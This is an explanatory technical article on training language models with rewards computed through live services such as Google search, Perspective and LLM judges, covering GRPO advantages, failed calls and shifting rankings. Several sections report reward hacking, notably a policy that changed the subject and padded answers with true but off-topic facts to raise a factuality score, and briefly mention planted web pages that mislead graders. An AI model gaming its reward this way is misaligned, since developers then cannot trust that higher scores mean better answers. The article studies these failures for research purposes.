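# Training rewards that depend on live third-party services

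## What does it mean for a reward to depend on a live service?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, receives a number called the reward, and changes slightly so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, apply it to models that have already learned to write by predicting text, usually to make them better at something specific such as mathematics or searching the web. What the model learns depends on where the reward comes from.

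A reward depends on a live service when the developer computes it using a service that someone else runs, such as a search engine, a public website, or a paid interface that rates text. Developers often compute rewards on their own machines instead. For example, a short script can compare the answer to an arithmetic problem with the correct one. But no short script can check a biography for errors or decide whether a message would offend its reader, so some developers use live services for tasks like these. The operator can change the service's responses at any time, and the training run continues with whatever responses it receives.

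### One round of training

Researchers call the model in training the policy because they treat it as a rule that turns prompts into answers or actions. In each round of training, the developer gives the policy a prompt, and the policy produces several rollouts. Each rollout is a complete attempt at the task, including any searches. A grader, which may be a simple program or another language model, assigns each rollout a reward. An update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the words in higher-reward rollouts more probable and those in lower-reward rollouts less probable.

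*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how much grading a training run can require. To train the first model in the report, the company sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step. Over 10,400 steps, that comes to more than five million graded rollouts, too many for any team of human markers.

"Better" and "worse" here are relative. An earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), introduced a rule that many developers have since adopted, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. It compares each rollout only with the other rollouts on the same prompt, through a quantity known as the group-relative advantage:

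advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four rollouts on one prompt earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update reinforces the first two rollouts and discourages the other two equally strongly. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates the standard deviation this way, dividing by the full group size. Software that divides by one less than the group size would give advantages of about ±0.87. Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation, which here gives advantages of +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the comparison gives the update no direction.

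Because the mean and standard deviation depend on every reward in the group, a mistaken reward for one rollout also changes the advantages of the other three.

In DeepSeek's mathematics and programming tasks, such mistakes are rare because the grader matches a final answer against a stored one or runs the policy's code against prepared test cases. A unit test, a small program that checks whether code produces the expected output, returns the same result for the same code whenever it is run, as does a proof checker, which verifies each step of a formal mathematical proof. If the result changed while the answer stayed the same, the developer would know that something had broken. When the reward depends on a live service, a changed result may mean only that the service has changed.

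### Four forms of dependence

A live service can enter the reward in four ways.

A live service can return the score itself. Google's Perspective API, for example, returns six toxicity scores between 0 and 1 for any text (*How Toxic Can You Get?*, 2025). A language model on another company's servers can also do this. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate real websites. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether the agent had completed each task, using screenshots and a record of its actions. A typical run needed 43,200 calls to that judge and cost about $545.

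A live service can supply evidence that a grader reads. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) sends claims from the policy's answer to Google through Serper, a search API (an interface that lets a program submit queries and get results). A second language model then decides whether the results support each claim.

The grader can score the live service's results by comparing them with documents already known to be relevant. In *DeepRetrieval* (2025), by Jiang, Lin and colleagues, the policy writes queries for the medical search engine PubMed and receives a higher reward when the results contain more of the papers on a prepared list.

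A live service can also supply the pages that the policy reads before the grader marks its answer against a fixed key. In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) let the policy search the live web, then graded its short answer by F1 score, which measures word overlap with a stored correct answer.

Reading pages in this way makes the reward depend on the service only indirectly. The grader in *DeepResearcher* never contacts a search engine, so the same answer to the same question always gets the same mark. The search engine affects the chance that the policy finds the right answer. If the search engine performs badly, rewards fall, but they are still accurate as long as the answer key is right. Training still depends on the service, because the update reinforces whatever queries and reading strategies led to correct answers with that particular search engine. The update does not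 train the policy to reproduce the pages, because Zheng and colleagues exclude the retrieved text from the calculation and count only the policy's own words.

A single training run can depend on live services in several ways. The agent in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches Google through Serper, fetches pages through Jina Reader, and uses one of Google's Gemini models to summarize each page. In the improved version, the same Gemini model also judges the final answer and returns the reward. The reward therefore depends on services from three outside companies, none of which the developer controls.

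### The reward and the quality behind it

A little notation makes the differences easier to see. Let x be the prompt, y the policy's answer, q the query that goes to the service, and S_t the service as it stands at time t, so that S_t(q) is whatever comes back. With g for the grader, the reward is

R = g(x, y, S_t(q))

*Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026) similarly describes a search engine as a black box that takes a query and returns a ranked list from a "volatile" index. The subscript t represents this volatility. For a unit test or a checked proof, the last term drops out, leaving R = g(x, y).

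| Role of the service | What q is | What S_t(q) is | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the score | The answer, or a record of the rollout | A rating or verdict | g passes it on, sometimes with other terms |
| Supplies evidence | A claim from the answer | Search results | g compares it with the answer |
| Returns results for scoring | The query the policy wrote, so q = y | A list of documents | g counts the known documents in it |
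| Supplies reading matter | A query from the middle of the rollout | Pages | Nowhere in g; it shapes y |

The developer ultimately cares about the actual quality of the answer, which we call V. Depending on the task, V might be whether a biography is true or whether an order went through on a shopping site. Nobody can compute V five million times, so the developer uses R instead. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, call their own reward, which checks answers against web documents, "a proxy for true factual correctness". *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) similarly treats the scores from Perspective and from OpenAI's moderation service as estimates of how offensive a text would seem, produced by systems without public documentation, and does not use them as ground truth.

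R and V can differ even without an outside service. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them. This is a form of reward hacking, which means gaining reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. A live service adds to this problem because part of the gap between R and V is now outside the developer's control, and the developer often can't see it. That part has four sources.

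A live service changes over time, so the same answer can receive a different reward on a different day. This is called nonstationarity. Yang and colleagues describe web pages as "dynamic and non-stationary" and count this among the main difficulties of training on them. If a page changes between two rollouts on the same prompt, any resulting difference in reward enters the group-relative advantage as though one attempt had been better. *ModalSearcher* (2026), which trains an agent on live web search, reduces this problem by storing tool results within each group of rollouts, and reports that this makes web search more stable "to some extent".

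Requests also fail at random. Sites block automated visitors, connections drop, and search providers cap the number of requests per second. Yang and colleagues built software that retries failed page loads and records whether the website or the model caused each failure. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) measured the effect of unhandled failures by making tool calls fail at random during training and testing the resulting models with working tools. A three-billion-parameter model tolerated low failure rates, but at 10% it learned more slowly and less steadily, and did clearly worse on every measure in the test.

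A third source is deliberate influence. Whoever publishes the pages that a service returns can write them to influence a grader or a policy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which planted documents caused a system that answers from retrieved text to give wrong answers. Those attacks targeted a system in use rather than a training run, but a grader that reads the same kind of document could be misled in the same way.

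A reward can also depend on service habits, which are regularities in how a service responds that are unrelated to the quality the reward is meant to measure. For example, *SearchArt* (2026) found that quotation marks in a query often caused its search API to return nothing, so it removed them before sending the query. Otherwise, a policy could well have learned to avoid quotation marks, which would have raised its reward without improving its research.

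Errors from these sources that affect good and bad answers alike are noise, which mostly slows training. Errors that correlate with something the policy can choose to do are worse, because the update cannot distinguish them from quality and will reinforce them. Service habits and planted pages that favour one answer both cause errors of this kind. Random failures can too, because a rollout with more searches is more likely to hit one. If one call in ten fails at random, a rollout with one search has a 10% chance of hitting a failure, while a rollout with ten searches has a 65% chance. If failures lower the reward, training therefore pushes the policy to search less, whether or not that gives better answers.

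### Why developers accept the dependence

Developers use live services partly for their coverage. Zheng and colleagues object that training on a fixed collection of documents assumes that the collection holds every fact the policy will need. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) compared live and stored search results on 246 questions for which its agent had run a text search. With the same queries, the agent answered 64.1% of the questions correctly using live Google results and 56.1% using results from a stored copy of Wikipedia. The comparison doesn't separate the breadth of the web from the quality of Google's ranking, but a developer who pays for live search gets both. A live service also has current facts, whereas a stored collection goes out of date.

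Another reason to use a live service is that it can save human labour. Chen and colleagues point out that the facts in a long answer, unlike mathematics and code, have no reliable, deterministic check, and that human checking is slow and expensive. They use a search engine and a second language model instead. *DeepRetrieval* needed no hand-written example queries, but someone still had to know which papers each search should find. The saving can be large on live websites. Yang and colleagues started from 412 demonstrations and about 2,200 practice tasks, whereas a leading open agent had relied on 278,000 recorded examples. Their small model completed 67% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test on real sites.

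The reason researchers stress most for using live services is that training should resemble use. They argue that an agent that will face adverts, broken pages and contradictory sources should meet them in training, and Zheng and colleagues call real web environments "a fundamental requirement". Results compiled by Wan and colleagues seem to support this view. On ten sets of questions, agents trained on static or simulated search averaged between 19% and 51% correct, and agents trained on the live web between 57% and 71%. But the agents also differed in their training data, algorithms and length of training (34 steps for *DeepResearcher*, 320 for the basic agent of Wan and colleagues), so the results cannot show how much of the gap is due to the live web. *ProMMSearchAgent* gives some reason to doubt that live training is a requirement. Its developers trained their agent with text search over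 a stored copy of Wikipedia, then tested it with live search. On InfoSeek, a set of questions about images, it answered 55.3% correctly, against 28.3% for the same model before training. Skills learned on a fixed collection can evidently carry over to the live web, but this result does not show whether live training would have taught more.

Live search also makes training slower and more expensive. *ProMMSearchAgent* reports that live search cost 50 cents per thousand calls and that tool calls took 13 times as long as with the local copy. Zheng and colleagues had to spread as many as 4,096 simultaneous requests over 50 servers, and they reused search results for up to seven days to reduce API calls. *SearchGym* (2026) calls the cost of training on commercial search prohibitive, and *REDSearcher* (2026) used a simulated web for early experiments, partly because the real interfaces were unstable.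 Other projects still train on live services. *SearchArt*, from July 2026, used Serper and Jina, and *ModalSearcher*, from November, trains its policy on the open web.

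## How does a web search become a score for an answer?

A developer who uses search results as evidence for a grader needs a procedure that turns them into one number. Chen and colleagues at Meta built one to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, to write long factual answers. The model answers from memory, and only the grader can search the web.

One example question is "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" The policy writes its reasoning, then an answer that gives the hospital's address first and calls the hospital one of the oldest in the country. The grader ignores the reasoning and scores the answer in four steps.

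1. A larger language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. The opening sentence yields at least two, one about the address and one about the hospital's age.
2. A program sends each claim to Google through Serper, with the claim itself as the query. It gets back up to ten results and keeps the title, link and snippet (the short extract shown under a link) of each.
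3. The larger model reads the claim beside its results and labels it supported or unsupported.
4. The program counts the supported claims, F, and all the claims, T.

*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software on which the Meta grader builds made about 60 calls per answer and took roughly 100 seconds. These calls included 23 searches, because an average answer had 14 sentences and 23 claims. Chen and colleagues put the original software at about two minutes per answer and cut this to under five seconds, mostly by running the calls in parallel, which does not reduce the number of searches. With about 4,000 training prompts, four rollouts each and 23 searches per answer, one run would send Google about 370,000 queries.

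### From Wikipedia to Google

Claim-by-claim checking began as a way to evaluate models, not to train them. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measured the accuracy of biographies written by chatbots. It broke each biography into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and reported the percentage that Wikipedia supported. Whole sentences were too coarse to mark right or wrong, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

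Their definition measures whether a chosen source supports a fact, which can differ from whether the fact is true. It gives every fact equal weight, however trivial. It also assumes that the source does not contradict itself, which is reasonable for Wikipedia but much less so for the open web. It measures only precision, so a model can improve its score by writing less, as Min and colleagues pointed out.

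FActScore checked each biography against a single Wikipedia page, so it could not confirm true facts that the page left out. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly names the director of *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page does not mention the director, so the fact counts as unsupported. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) searches Google instead, by default five times per fact. On 786 facts from biographies, Zhao and colleagues found that FActScore agreed with human checkers 70% of the time and SAFE 84%, although SAFE took 28 minutes per answer. Their own method, which tries Wikipedia first and makes a single Google search only if that fails, reached 89%. Searching Google clearly improved on using one Wikipedia page, but additional searches mostly returned duplicates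 and noise.

The Meta grader is derived from a third method, VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024). VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction, and runs one search per claim. Song and colleagues also had people label 320 claims using the search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the inconclusive cases into a single "unsupported" category.

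That decision matters a lot once F becomes part of a reward. Of the 144 claims in this sample that were not supported, the search results contradicted 9 and gave conflicting evidence on 7. The other 128 failed only because the search found too little evidence to confirm them. Chen and colleagues' "hallucination rate" is the share of claims in this merged category, so it includes true claims that Google's results did not confirm.

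### The reward formula

The full reward has three terms:

R = F/(T+1) + λ log(1+F) + μ · 1[a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer]

An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero when an answer contains no claims. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. In the third term, 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The judge is the original, untrained Llama model, which writes its own answer to the question and then decides which of the two is better. It is instructed not to check facts. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count.

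Suppose one answer makes 5 claims, all supported, and another makes 50, of which 40 are supported. On the first term alone, the short answer gets 5/6 = 0.83 and the long one gets 40/51 = 0.78. The policy would learn to prefer the short answer, although the long one contains eight times as many supported facts. With λ at 0.1 and natural logarithms, the detail term adds 0.18 to the short answer and 0.37 to the long one. The totals become 1.01 and 1.16, so the long answer scores higher.

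The result is sensitive to λ. The two answers tie when λ is about 0.026, and at 0.01, another value that Chen and colleagues tried, the short answer still wins by 0.85 to 0.82. The third term can also change which answer wins. With μ at 0.1 and no detail term, a judge who prefers only the long answer raises its score from 0.78 to 0.88, above the short answer's.

Short answers have an advantage beyond the arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. The main cause seemed to be that GPT-4o ran out of the facts it recalled most reliably and moved on to less certain ones. A policy rewarded for precision can therefore raise its reward just by stopping early. The added 1 slightly offsets this, since a single correct claim earns only 0.5.

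### What the policy learned

Chen and colleagues report that rewarding factuality alone taught the policy to write much shorter and less detailed answers. They also saw the policy change the subject. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. Each fact passed the check, and neither F nor T depends on the question, so the answer scored well on both precision and detail.

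Their comparison of reward designs supports the second observation better than the first. The numbers below are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is the percentage of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's.

| Training reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
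| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

With precision as the only reward, the total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40, but the number of supported claims rose. These answers were at least as detailed as the original model's but less relevant, which is why GPT-4o favored them less. Adding the detail term gave the best precision in the table, the second-highest number of supported claims and the worst win rate, so anyone looking only at F and T would have chosen this version. When Chen and colleagues inspected its answers, they found that the policy had padded them with general statements that were true but had little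 to do with the question.

The paper's main model was trained with λ at zero, so its reward used precision and the judge but not the detail term. Its hallucination rate was 23.1 percentage points lower than the original model's, and its answers had 23% more supported facts. Its Bellevue answer left out a founder and a number of emergency visits that the original model had invented.

Reinforcement learning produced only part of that gain. Chen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate sample answers, using the one VeriScore rated most precise for each prompt. This raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, and reinforcement learning then added about 12 points. A simpler method, which learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. The live reward's main advantage over that method was keeping the answers useful.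 *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues), which uses a pass-or-fail reward, also found that rewards on a continuous scale improved factuality but somewhat reduced quality elsewhere.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had less success with the same reward in *Only Say What You Know*, where they trained several models with it to compare against their own method. Precision for Llama-3.1-8B went from 62.9% to 63.0%. Recall, which compares the number of supported claims with the number expected for the topic, rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. The trained model stated more facts at the same error rate. For Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open model of similar size, precision barely moved and recall fell slightly. Luo and colleagues used different prompts, a different starting model and GPT-5 as the checker, and researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Still, their results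 are a reason not to expect a 23-point improvement from this reward in general.

### Where the search engine affects F

Google's responses enter the count at five points, and an error at any of them can change F while the answer stays the same.

The score depends first on the wording of the query, because two wordings of the same fact can bring back different pages. Rajendhran and colleagues compared searches that used extracted claims with searches that used the original sentences, and only 17% of the links from the claim searches also appeared in the sentence searches. The scores were more stable than the links. Their faster checker, which used the sentence searches, produced scores that correlated at 0.80 with those of the original software. But two sets of scores with that correlation can still differ considerably on a single answer, and the update compares single answers. If the search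 for an awkwardly worded true claim returns no useful page, F drops by one.

Search ranking determines which ten results the grader receives. In the human study by Song and colleagues, the first result supported or contradicted the claim 35.6% of the time, and the tenth only 13.3%. If the page that would have confirmed a claim ranks eleventh, the grader doesn't receive it. A highly ranked page that repeats a common mistake can add a false claim to F.

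The grader reads only a snippet of each page. Song and colleagues describe a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The claim failed because no snippet mentioned both the tigers and the period. Claims that pass tend to resemble sentences in an encyclopedia, which a snippet can match almost word for word. Snippets can also mislead by leaving out context, which Zhao and colleagues suggest is one reason SAFE did worse than their own method. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) collects text from whole web pages instead, which addresses this problem but not the ranking.

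VeriScore's search step, as Song and colleagues describe it, sets no limit on the age of a page, so an old page can support an outdated figure and raise F. A recent page can also count against a claim that was correct when the policy's training data ended. Neither Song and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues measured how often these errors occur.

Finally, a search can fail. If the program passes an empty list of results to the checking model, the claim will probably count as unsupported, so F falls and T stays the same. If the program drops the claim, T falls as well, which does less damage to the score. Chen and colleagues do not say which their software does.

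Short answers get noisier rewards because each error changes the score more. Rejecting one true claim lowers the first term by 1/(T+1), which is 0.17 for an answer with 5 claims and 0.02 for one with 50.

Under this formula, adding a claim raises the expected value of the first term only if the claim's chance of passing the check is greater than F/(T+1). For the answer with 40 supported claims out of 50, that threshold is 0.78. A true but obscure fact that Google's snippets would confirm half the time falls below it. Including that fact lowers the expected reward exactly as much as including a doubtful claim with the same chance of passing, so training discourages both. A detail term with λ at 0.1 lowers the threshold only to about 0.70. This follows from the arithmetic, and none of these studies tested whether policies really drop such facts.

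### What the evaluation can show

Chen and colleagues knew that a policy might learn to score well with its grader instead of becoming more accurate, so they used their fast grader only for training and evaluated the results with the original VeriScore software. They call this "partial evidence" that the policy had not simply overfitted to one VeriScore judge.

The evaluation provides evidence about the judge. The training grader used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to extract and check claims, while the original software uses two smaller models that Song and colleagues trained for those jobs. If the policy had found a phrasing that fooled only the larger model, the evaluation would probably have exposed it.

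But the original VeriScore also searches Google through Serper and judges claims from the snippets. If Google ranks a page with a popular error first, both graders can count the error as a supported fact. If snippets rarely confirm a certain kind of true claim, a policy that stops making such claims scores higher on both. The evaluation would record each of these as a gain in factuality. The GPT-4o win rate doesn't detect these problems either, because it measures how well an answer follows the request, not whether its claims are true.

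The choice of search engine may make only a modest difference. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE, and the two versions' counts correlated at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported ones. Part of that correlation arises simply because longer answers contain more of both. The experiment was also preliminary, and it does not rule out that a policy trained on Google's results would drift towards claims on which the two sources disagree.

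Chen and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that training might bias the model towards the "quirks" of the tools that check it. They had no human checks, citing the cost, which Min and colleagues had put at $4 per answer. At that price, checking all six benchmarks would be expensive. But one of the six is a set of 183 biographies, the kind of text Min and colleagues used to estimate the price. Having people check both the original and the trained model's answers on that set would have cost about $1,500.

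## What happens when the service changes during training?

The calculations so far assumed that Google returns the same results for the same claim throughout training, but those results can change during a long run. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small search agent that made 73.2 million searches and page visits. They used a local collection of web pages, partly because live calls were slow. A search through Serper took about 1.5 seconds, and a page fetch through Jina Reader took 7.9 seconds. At those speeds, the same calls would have taken nine years one after another, or about a week with 500 running at once.

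Individual calls fail within seconds, while rankings, advertisements and quotas can change from one day to the next. Facts and the models behind scoring services change over months. The group-relative advantage reduces the effect of some of these changes and magnifies others, depending largely on whether a change affects every rollout in a group equally.

### Failed and slow calls

The four rollouts earned rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. If the grader's call to the live service had timed out on the second answer, the software could have recorded a zero even though the answer was correct.

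| What happens | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Every call works | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| The second call fails and scores zero | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| The developer drops the failed rollout | 1, –, 0, 0 | +1.41, –, −0.71, −0.71 |

The second correct answer's advantage falls from +1 to about −0.58, so the update makes a correct answer less likely. The failure also makes the update reinforce the other correct answer more strongly and penalize the two wrong ones less. Dropping the failed rollout wastes an attempt but keeps the signs of the remaining advantages correct.

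If every rollout has the same probability p of failure, a correct answer earns 1 − p on average and a wrong one earns zero. Because correct answers still earn more, training moves in the same direction, but more slowly and with more noise.

Developers of live systems work hard to prevent failures. A single training step in *DeepResearcher* could require up to 40,960 tool calls (256 questions, 16 rollouts per question and up to ten calls per rollout), while providers imposed limits such as 200 requests per second. *DeepResearcher* retried calls that raised errors. Retrying helps with a dropped connection, but some websites sent automated visitors irrelevant pages, which can look like successful responses.

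The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, notes that after a bad rollout, the developer can't easily tell whether the policy or the service was at fault. Alibaba's team put a software layer between the agent and its tools. It limits the rate of requests, stores results, retries after timeouts and switches to a backup search API when the main one fails. The report calls the resulting interface "deterministic", which seems too strong. A backup engine will rank pages differently, so switching avoids a failure but changes the ranking. If the switch happens partway through a group of rollouts, some will use one engine and some the other.

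*AgentCPM-Explore* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) takes a blunter approach. Its software looks for slow responses, server error codes and unusual patterns of delay. When one of these problems makes a rollout fail, the software removes the rollout from the batch or gives it a neutral reward. The developers say that environmental noise made training collapse quickly, but they publish no curves because those runs used an earlier set-up. The experiment with randomly failing tools, in which a 10% failure rate did clear damage, is better evidence of how much failures hurt.

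### Failures that depend on the policy's behaviour

Suppose a policy can research a question with 3 searches and be right half the time, or with 20 searches and be right 60% of the time. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, but any failed search reduces the reward to 0. If 2% of searches fail, the average reward is 0.5 × 0.98³ = 0.47 for the quick method and 0.6 × 0.98²⁰ = 0.40 for the thorough one, so training favours the less accurate method. The two methods break even at a failure rate of about 1.1%, which is low enough for a developer to overlook.

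Retries solve this version of the problem. With three independent attempts per search, a 2% failure rate falls to less than one in 100,000, and the thorough method again does better. But retries do little when the query itself causes the failure. A quoted query that returned nothing from the search API in *SearchArt* would probably return nothing again. An empty list of results may not come with an error code, so a filter that looks for server errors could miss it.

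A policy that learned to avoid quotation marks would lose a useful way to search. Qu and colleagues show a rollout in which their agent had to identify an author from six biographical clues. After rejecting more than 20 candidates, it searched for "recurring nightmare", "wolf" and "interview" as quoted phrases and found an interview that identified the author, though the quotation marks may not have been essential.

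The same logic applies if long or unusual queries time out more often than short, common ones. The policy gets less reward when it writes them, so it learns to avoid them. None of these projects measured this effect with a live service. The closest evidence comes from a length limit that Alibaba's team set themselves. They trained three versions of their agent, with limits of about 32,000, 48,000 or 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, on problems chosen to suit the largest limit. Responses grew longer under the largest limit, stayed level under the middle one and became shorter under the smallest. According to the team, attempts that exceeded the limit scored zero, which pushed the policy towards shorter solutions.

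The shorter responses and rising reward are presented as a gain in efficiency, which they may be if the limit is fixed. But a policy that had learned to avoid timeouts would produce the same training curves.

*AgentCPM-Explore* also reports "learned avoidance". When its developers removed either the filter for badly formatted outputs or the filter for very short and very long rollouts, the policy became cautious or repetitive. They think training had penalized sound reasoning for small errors. Those filters mostly deal with the model's own mistakes, so the result supports the general mechanism but doesn't show that a service can trigger it.

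A long rollout can fail because of the policy's own behaviour rather than the service. *SearchArt* compared successful and unsuccessful rollouts and found that many of those that reached the length limit had repeated unproductive searches. It therefore penalised redundant searching instead of excluding every overlong rollout from training. Alibaba's team excluded some overlong rollouts because training on all the failures had made their policy unstable.

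Filtering can instead encourage too much searching. *AgentCPM-Explore* removes rollouts that failed because of the service but keeps successful rollouts that had a timeout. A policy that searches more encounters more timeouts, so if the filter wrongly attributes some bad answers to timeouts, more of that policy's bad answers go unpenalised.

### Rankings, advertisements and quotas

*SearchArt* lists rate limits, changing pages, advertisements and search-optimised content (pages written to rank highly) among the hazards of training on live services. It says these add considerable variance but does not measure it. Its software removes advertisements from the results and stores both results and pages. A repeated query returns the stored results, and the software fetches each page only once, so the policy keeps seeing a page as it was on the first visit.

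*SearchArt* and *DeepResearcher* both reuse search results only for identical queries. Two rollouts on the same prompt can therefore receive results collected days apart if one repeats a stored query and the other words it slightly differently.

A uniform change in scores does no harm by itself if it happens between groups. If a service starts to rate every answer 0.1 lower, the group mean also falls by 0.1 and the advantages stay the same. A change partway through a group does affect the advantages. Suppose four equally good answers would all have scored 0.7, but the service changes after rating two of them. The rewards are 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this small difference, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two answers were right and two were wrong. The rule in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* only subtracts the mean,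 which would give ±0.05.

Changes in a search engine's ranking rarely affect a whole group of rollouts equally, because the rollouts send different queries. One wording may have returned the right page in third place last week but return it in eleventh place now, while another wording still works. Training will then shift the policy towards the second wording, which suits the engine's current behaviour but doesn't make the policy better at research.

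If a provider lowers its rate limit, requests can time out, most likely in the rollouts that search the most. At 200 requests per second, a burst of 4,096 requests clears in about 20 seconds. At 20 per second, it would take 205 seconds, which exceeds the 180-second timeout of the client software in *AgentCPM-Explore*. Changing provider can also be expensive. Qu and colleagues estimate that the 45.8 million searches in their run would have cost about $46,000 through Serper and $229,000 through SerpAPI, a competitor.

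Some developers use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) instead of comparing rollouts within a group. In PPO, a second network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect, and the update uses the difference between the actual reward and that prediction, called the advantage. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) argues that methods without a value function find it harder to tell accidentally high rewards from good behaviour. A value function may help with random luck, but if the service changes and all scores drop uniformly, it still predicts the old level. Every rollout then looks worse than it should until the value function learns the new level, unless the software also recentres the advantages across the batch.

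### New facts and retrained models

A company may retrain a scoring model only every few months and without notice, as happened with Perspective, but the scores then change all at once. A uniform shift like this can do serious damage if the developer has converted the scores to pass or fail.

Suppose the pass mark is 0.5 and four answers score 0.62, 0.58, 0.54 and 0.45. The first three pass and get an advantage of +0.58 each, while the fourth gets −1.73. If the service is then retrained and every score drops by 0.1, only the first answer passes. Its advantage is now +1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. Training now discourages the second and third answers, which it encouraged before, even though the service still ranks the four answers in the same order. If the scores dropped by 0.2 instead, all four would fail and the prompt would provide no training signal. The claim-by-claim reward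 has many such thresholds, since each claim either counts as supported or doesn't.

Sometimes the correct answer changes during training. When Apple gets a new CEO, the old name becomes the wrong answer to "Who is the current CEO of Apple?" A grader with a fixed answer key will still give full marks to a policy that recalls the old name from memory and zero to one that searches the web and finds the new name, so training discourages searching.

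When a company changes its chief executive, a grader that searches the live web for evidence may at first reject the right answer, because most pages still name the previous one. Once newer pages rank highly enough, the grader starts rewarding the new name instead. The developer should want this change because it corrects the reward, if a little late.

Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by removing time-sensitive questions, giving the Apple question as an example. This protects the answer key, but it also removes the questions for which live search has the clearest advantage over a stored collection. A developer could instead put a date in the question and ask who held the post on 1 March 2025. The answer to a dated question can still change, though. One training question in *LiteResearcher* asks for the world's population in 2025, an estimate that statisticians revise.

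### How fast can a reward move before a learner loses track?

The multi-armed bandit, a simpler problem from probability theory, gives some idea of what happens when the service changes. A gambler chooses one of K slot machines, or arms, in each of T rounds, and can learn an arm's average payout only by playing it. Regret is the total payout lost compared with choosing whichever arm is best in each round.

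Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, allowed the average payouts to change, but limited the total amount of change. If μ(k, t) is the average payout of arm k in round t, their condition is

Σₜ maxₖ |μ(k, t) − μ(k, t+1)| ≤ V_T

The largest change in any arm's average payout from each round to the next, summed over all rounds, must not exceed the variation budget, V_T. A budget of 1 allows an arm's average payout to fall from 1 to 0 between two rounds, or to fall by 0.01 a hundred times.

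Regret is the payout lost by not always choosing the best arm, or option. When payouts can change, it has been proved that no strategy can guarantee regret below the order of (K·V_T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where K is the number of arms, T is the number of rounds, and V_T is the variation budget, which limits the total change in average payouts. When payouts are fixed, good strategies achieve the order of √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the regret is about 1,000 with fixed payouts and roughly 10,000 with two arms and a variation budget of 1.

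An example based on the proof shows where the extra loss comes from. Divide the million rounds into 100 batches of 10,000. In each batch, one arm chosen at random pays 0.01 more on average than the others. The changes add up to about 1, which uses up the budget. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 through random noise takes around 1/0.01² = 10,000 plays. By the time the gambler has identified the better arm, the batch is over and another arm may be better. The gambler loses about 0.01 in a large share of the rounds, for a total of the order of 10,000.

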